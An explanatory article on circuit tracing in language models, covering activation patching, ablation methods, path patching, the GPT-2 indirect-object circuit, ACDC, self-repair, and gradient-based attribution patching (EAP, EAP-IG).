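# Circuit tracing in language models: from feature attribution to tests by intervention

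## What is a circuit in a language model?

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model influence one another and the model's output, and for drawing those influences as a graph. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Developers write a language model's training procedure, but training produces the model's computations in the form of billions of unlabelled numbers. A circuit is a small part of the model, a few of its units and the connections among them, that a researcher claims carries out some behaviour. To test this hypothesis, the researcher changes those units and checks whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

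A model may answer "Austin" to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From that answer alone, we can't tell whether the model represented Texas as an intermediate step or used a learned association from "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Circuit researchers mostly describe its internals using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studied very small models with at most two layers.

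For each token the model looks up a vector, the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. "Reading" means multiplying the stream by a matrix, and "writing" means adding a vector to it. Nothing else changes the stream, so its final value is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum (\text{outputs of attention heads}) + \sum (\text{outputs of MLP blocks})$$

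At the last position, a final matrix turns this sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. This matrix is also linear, so apart from a rescaling step, a researcher can split the score for "Austin" into direct contributions from each part of the model.

The parts are MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks and attention heads. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called MLP neurons, takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Only attention heads move information between positions. In the Dallas question, the information the model retrieves about Dallas first appears at the token "Dallas", but the model has to produce the answer at the end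 of the prompt, so heads have to carry information from one position to the other.

A head does two jobs, and the algebra separates them. Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head adds this vector at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. Each is the share that position $i$ takes from a position $j$ at or before $i$, and the shares for each $i$ add up to 1. Only the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (for "query" and "key") enter the pattern directly, so researchers call this half of the head the QK circuit. It determines which positions the head reads from. The product $W_O W_V$ ("output" and "value") is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

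The split has odd consequences, some visible even in a one-layer model. Suppose a head at the word "in" or "at" attends to an earlier "keep" and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". What it copies depends only on "keep", so a head that helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs.

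"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" introduced a technique of freezing attention patterns, which later tracing methods borrowed. Researchers run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the patterns fixed at the recorded values. Each head is then a fixed linear map. In a model with attention heads and no MLP blocks, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so they split exactly into a sum of contributions. A trace with frozen patterns shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended to those positions.

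### Features and superposition

Heads and MLP blocks are parts of the architecture, and there is no reason to expect each one to represent a single concept. Researchers therefore also use the term "feature" for a unit of representation or computation that is meant to correspond to one concept. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses three working definitions without committing to any.

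The current use of "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. The essay treats features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars, and others each respond to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers slowly rotated an image that activated one curve neuron, that neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started.

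Other neurons responded to several things with nothing obvious in common. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations.

The essay's proposed explanation was superposition. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then looks like a faint activation of some others, but this interference is tolerable because most features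 are inactive most of the time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that this can happen. Its networks had to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions, such as five features into two, and then recover them. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at an angle to the others, and a nonlinear step filtered out small amounts of interference. Researchers dispute whether superposition also explains polysemantic neurons in full-sized models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now rejects the explanation that *Zoom In* gave for InceptionV1, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that language-model neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

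### Circuits and their scope

*Zoom In* defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network. The nodes are neurons or directions, and an edge is the weight between two nodes in adjacent layers. For example, a neuron that detects cars has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom.

In a transformer, edges can skip layers, since any component can read what any earlier one wrote to the residual stream. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives a definition that allows such edges. The whole model is a directed graph $G = (N, E)$, where $N$ is the set of components and $E$ is the set of direct causal pathways between them. A circuit is a subgraph $C = (N_C, E_C)$ with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$.

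A minimal circuit has two attention heads. Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again. A head in an early layer writes, at each position, which token came just before. At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the position of B, because the token before it was A, and copies B as the prediction. The edge between the two heads runs through the QK half of the second head. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) named the second head an induction head and found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

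A circuit can cover one prompt, a task, or every input, so two researchers who both say "the circuit for X" may be making claims of very different scope.

The graph for a single prompt describes one computation the model performed. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, find what caused the attention of each head among them, and repeat the search upstream until nothing remains to explain. They applied this method to indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and found that the circuits fell into clusters. The clusters followed the order of the names in GPT-2 and lower-level changes of wording in Pythia-160M, both small models. A graph from one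 prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles another prompt, even when a person would call the two the same task.

Circuits for a task average over such differences. The researcher scores every edge on each example in a dataset, averages the scores, and keeps the top edges. Rai and colleagues object that this procedure assumes a single mechanism and has no step that could reveal a second one. They wrote variants of four common tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They measured circuit faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains after the researcher ablates (removes the information from) everything outside the circuit. A score of 1 is ideal. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and then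 asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Averaging can also hide a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues pooled the box task with arithmetic and found a single circuit that scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on arithmetic. The circuit for arithmetic alone, however, scored −0.17 on boxes. So a high score on a task does not show that the model has one mechanism for it.

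A circuit found for one task may also matter to other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits built from different units. Ablating a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Ablating a circuit made of neurons hurt its own task more than other tasks, by an average of about 30% of baseline accuracy.

The most ambitious circuit descriptions cover all inputs. Elhage and colleagues (2021) came close to this for one-layer models without MLP blocks by writing each head as a pair of tables that hold for any text. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. For larger models, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the graph for one prompt from the "global weights" that underlie all such graphs. The global weights were often harder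 to interpret because they interfere with one another, but the paper does use them to explain the addition of small numbers. Most of its analysis is of single prompts.

### Why reading a concept off a model is not enough

An easier way to look for Texas inside a model is to use a linear probe. A researcher records activations, the internal values that the model computes, on many prompts, some about Texas and some not, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations. The model may still not use it, since the probe is not part of the model and the later layers may use entirely different directions. A probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, due to Elazar and colleagues, which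 is to remove the direction that the probe found and measure how much the model's performance changes.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of about 0.67, yet removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen link. However, further interventions on queries and keys suggested that depth plays some part in setting the attention pattern, so a null result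 from one ablation does not prove that a model never uses a variable.

The gap also appears in a full language model, though less cleanly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the difference was much narrower. Features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features still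 flipped 8.5%.

### The five steps of a trace

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. A circuit trace needs two more steps in between, because a network has many parts and most of them have little to do with the behaviour being studied. For the Dallas question, the full sequence would be as follows.

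1. Choose the nodes. They can be heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, as in Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, or learned features, as in Ameisen and colleagues. Here they should be fine enough that one node, or a small group, could stand for Texas.
2. Estimate their influence. Each pair of connected nodes gets an attribution, a number that estimates how much the first contributes to the second. The nodes also get attributions to the logit for "Austin".
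3. Prune. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained, which still leaves hundreds of nodes.
4. Describe what is left. The researcher looks at other texts that activate each node and at the tokens whose scores it raises, then gives it a label. If several nodes respond to Houston, San Antonio and the Alamo, "Texas" is a reasonable guess.
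5. Intervene. If the graph runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, then replacing the values of the Texas nodes with those of the matching nodes for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the model relies on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should make little difference.

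## How does an intervention show that a component matters?

Replacing the Texas nodes with California nodes is a case of activation patching. The researcher overwrites an internal value with its value from a run on another prompt, then lets the rest of the model run. Ablation does the same with a replacement meant to carry no useful information. Unlike a probe, both methods test whether later layers use the value. But the result depends on the replacement and on how those layers respond to it.

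### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The following patching experiment on this prompt uses made-up numbers.

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a counterfactual prompt that changes one fact, "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a measure. The usual one is the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual.
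3. Run the model on the clean prompt and store one activation, such as the output of an MLP block at the landmark's position.
4. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, but overwrite that activation with the stored one. Everything downstream now computes from the new value.
5. Read off the logit difference again. Suppose it is 1.

The patch has moved the logit difference by 3 out of a possible 6, so it restores half of the behaviour:

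$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{counterfactual}}{\text{clean} - \text{counterfactual}} = \frac{1 + 2}{4 + 2} = 0.5$$

The researcher repeats this for other layers and positions. The scores need not add up to 1, because a late activation from the clean run includes what earlier layers contributed to it. Two patches along the same route can therefore each restore the whole behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is close to linear in the residual stream. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. The model strongly favours "Paris" on the counterfactual prompt, so a patch that only damages the model will reduce this preference and look like a partial recovery of "Rome". Checking the two logits separately exposes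 this.

A patch can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Using the Louvre as the counterfactual finds components that deal with the landmark, and using an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt finds components that deal with language. Neither experiment would find a component that registers "the answer is a place", since that holds for all three prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore treats the counterfactual as defining the task, and uses one set that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content. Small changes are also easier to interpret. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

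### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is less specific because it shows only whether the model needs any of the information a component carries. For the Colosseum prompt, that information could be the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters. The paper studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice, but it averaged over sentences with three different names. An average over the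 original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the task requires.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value from a run on another input. The replacement is a value the model did produce, but it carries information from that input. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts, and the effect still varied a lot between replacements.

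Zero, mean and resample ablation can all have side effects unrelated to the component's function. Just before the final matrix, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shrank the divisor on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. A smaller divisor enlarges every remaining logit. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could even raise the correct token's score when the head had been supporting that token.

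### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising, as in the Colosseum example, puts a clean value into a counterfactual run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a counterfactual value into a clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show that these experiments find different components. Suppose component C drives the output and has two inputs, A and B. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

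| Gate | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0: the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0: nothing changes |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1: nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1: the behaviour returns |

So noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and misses both inputs of the OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. In a transformer, an AND can arise where a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR where two heads perform the same function in parallel. Finding no effect with only one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

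Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising the neuron alone restores the whole behaviour, because its clean value already reflects the clean words and the clean head. So a successful denoising patch may reveal only a cross-section of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming that a circuit is complete by noising everything outside it at once, on prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to handle.

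### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it, so the result can't distinguish a direct effect on the output from one that runs through another component. Path patching isolates a single edge. Wang and colleagues introduced a version that takes four forward passes to measure the effect of a sending head on a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
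2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its counterfactual value and every other attention head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The second step leaves MLP blocks free to respond, so an "edge" between two heads in this method can pass through MLP blocks.

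Wang and colleagues used this technique to reverse-engineer indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. To their knowledge, it was the largest end-to-end attempt of its kind in a language model. Across 100,000 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model ranked the correct name, here "Mary", above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

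"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits. Path patching from each head directly to the output identified a few late heads, three of which supported the right name. Further rounds of path patching identified heads that affect the queries of those three, and so what they attend to, and then heads that supply information to the heads just found. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

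| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, giving another signal that the name repeats |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Read the second "John" from the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
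| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when a researcher ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. To check that name mover heads copy names, they took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's OV matrix and the final matrix, and looked at the top five tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

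A finer experiment asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that altered one and kept the other. They found that a simple sum predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

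$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. When both were inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, 87% of the logit difference remained. A stricter test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. For sets of heads selected by a greedy search, these differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. It also leaves out the MLP blocks, although ablating all those after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

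The circuit did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra mention of "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) revisited prompts in which both names repeat and found that the isolated circuit did better on them than the full model. One S-inhibition head in the circuit attended about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but ablating the rest of the model made it favour "John" by more than two to one.

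The circuit's name may also be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced it in GPT-2 Medium and concluded that part of it is a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

### ACDC: automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each round of patching by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this choice with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies clean prompts, counterfactual prompts and a threshold $\tau$.

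1. Write the model as a graph $G$ of heads and MLP blocks. Store all activations on the counterfactual prompts, and let the candidate circuit $H$ start as the whole graph.
2. Begin at the output. Take one edge into the current node and replace what travels along it with the counterfactual value, giving a smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Compare predictions using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Delete the edge for good if

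$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Otherwise restore the edge. Test the remaining edges into the node, then move to the next node upstream.

GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On these prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and together they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the indirect-object task, one ACDC run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

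Each edge needs its own test, so a graph of 32,000 edges takes about 32,000 forward passes over the dataset, or 1.6 million single-prompt runs for 50 prompts. The nine-head run used a coarser graph and took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. The next section covers gradient estimates, which avoid testing edges one by one.

ACDC is also sensitive to its settings. Conmy and colleagues tried it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs and scored how well it separated true edges from false ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It scored 1 on both with zero ablation, but 0.68 and 0.20 with counterfactual activations. On a model that completes Python documentation, however, zero ablation gave a circuit that had more edges and matched the model less closely than the one found with counterfactual activations. On the indirect-object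 task, ACDC found the negative name movers only at a very low threshold, which also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

OR gates cause a more predictable failure. In a toy model with a single OR gate, ACDC found only one of the two inputs. It deleted the first input it tested, because the other was enough to produce the output, and then had to keep the second. The order of testing determines which input ACDC keeps.

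In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues run noising and denoising side by side. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the ADDER case, the inputs to a node contribute separately and their effects add up. In GPT-2 small, removing two AND edges into the same node did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing one OR edge did little damage, though this partly follows from the labelling, since an edge only counts as OR if noising missed it.

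Chen and colleagues added the combined method to ACDC and two other search algorithms and tested it on three tasks. At the same number of edges, the new circuits preserved the behaviour about as well as circuits from noising alone. Removing the new circuits from the model hurt performance more, which suggests that they had captured more of the alternatives. They also varied less across random seeds. On the indirect-object task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and AND gates joined heads with different functions. If one of the two searches returns a much larger circuit than the other, the method will mislabel some ADDER edges as AND or OR edges. It also has no label for other relations, such as a node that responds to exactly one of its two inputs.

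### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, and the negative name movers had become less negative. Researchers call this self-repair. Without accounting for it, we would conclude from the ablation that the three main heads for the task hardly matter.

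Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and everything downstream responds. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although ablation should also disrupt later layers and so make the total effect at least as large.

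Two responses to ablating an attention layer accounted for the gap. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

The MLP response is repair only in a loose sense. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. The head's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0.3, and it isn't obvious which should count as its importance.

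Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text, defining

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the last term is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it for many late heads in several model families, but it was erratic. For the same head, compensation could be almost absent on one token and exceed the original contribution on another.

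Part of this repair came from the smaller LayerNorm divisor, which by a rough estimate offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. A few neurons accounted for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, the most active repair neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't find them once and freeze them.

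Circuit discovery can tolerate a good deal of self-repair because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that 30% of a large effect is still easy to see. Self-repair is more likely to hide components near the threshold, or those in narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete, as with the name movers. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, or to freeze LayerNorm during the intervention, and suggest path patching as an alternative to patching whole components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by ablating a chosen set, then ablating the remaining components in turn to find those whose effect has grown.

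It is still unclear why models have this capacity. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that each does it if earlier heads have not. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, but induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a fixed property of the intact model, and that zero, mean and resample ablations each reveal it at a different "dose". Its evidence comes from experiments on four instruction-tuned models and the indirect-object circuit. This account fits the MLP example well, since the −0.7 is there before any intervention. It less obviously fits the backup name movers, because several of them behave quite differently from name movers until the main heads are removed.

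## How can gradients estimate the effect of many interventions?

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for every node or edge, which becomes impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Patching each of them would take 2.7 billion passes, and averaging over many prompts would take more. Gradients can be used to estimate the effects of these patches with less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation.

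### Attribution patching

Take one activation, such as a head's output at one position. Write $m(a)$ for the logit difference on the clean prompt when a researcher sets that activation to $a$ and lets the rest of the model run. A noising patch moves the activation from its clean value to its counterfactual value, so its true effect is $m(a_{\text{cf}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$. If $m$ is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the clean value is enough to predict the effect:

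$$m(a_{\text{cf}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{cf}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

A first-order Taylor approximation estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to that activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient of the logit difference is 0.8. The estimate is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. If the activation is a vector, the researcher multiplies matching components of the change and the gradient, then adds up the products.

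Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the technique under that name. It takes three passes for each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store every activation again.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference on the clean prompt and store the gradient at every activation.

A backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output, so it computes the gradients at late activations on its way to the early ones. Estimating each node's effect then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. For denoising, the researcher uses the gradients from the counterfactual run instead.

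Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

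The estimates for all the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the layer. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way, because a later head's activation already contains part of an earlier head's effect. The method also varies one activation at a time, so it is badly suited to studying how several patched activations interact.

### From nodes to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. An edge from node $u$ to node $v$ carries $u$'s output into $v$'s input. Patching it changes that input by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual. Because $v$'s input is a plain sum of what earlier nodes wrote to the residual stream, a small change has the same effect on $v$ whichever edge it arrives by. One gradient, taken at $v$'s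 input, therefore serves every edge into $v$:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v}\, m$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs no more passes than the node version. It scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small in two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The researcher then keeps the edges whose scores are largest in magnitude.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered manually discovered circuits about as well as ACDC or better, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the small model that completes Python documentation, the EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. The worst overestimates they examined were on edges from the embeddings, where the logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, so the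 initial slope overstated the total change. As with self-repair, such errors do little harm as long as the important edges still rank near the top. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

### Flat gradients and integrated gradients

Underestimates are a bigger problem, because a researcher may discard an important node and never look at it again. Consider the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with slope 1 up to $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Suppose $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is −3 × 0 = 0, but $f$ actually falls from 1 to 0. Using the gradient at 0, which is 1, gives an estimate of size 3, three times the actual change.

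EAP gives every edge a score of zero when the measure is KL divergence, which ACDC uses. KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so all its gradients there are zero.

Integrated gradients avoid this by using the average slope along the whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced them in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to attribute a network's output to its inputs. For input $i$, with $x'$ as the starting point and $x$ as the end point:

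$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, which gives an estimate of 3 × 1/3 = 1, equal to the true change. With several inputs, the attributions add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states for differentiable functions.

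Researchers replace the integral with an average over a few evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own backward pass. In the example, five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) give an estimate of 0.6, and ten points give 0.9.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model forward and backward on each blend, and averages the gradients. With $e$ and $e'$ for the clean and counterfactual embeddings and $n$ for the number of blends:

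$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e - e')\right)$$

The blends don't correspond to real text, but most of them lie outside the flat region around the clean run, so EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues used five blends and found that three would have been enough.

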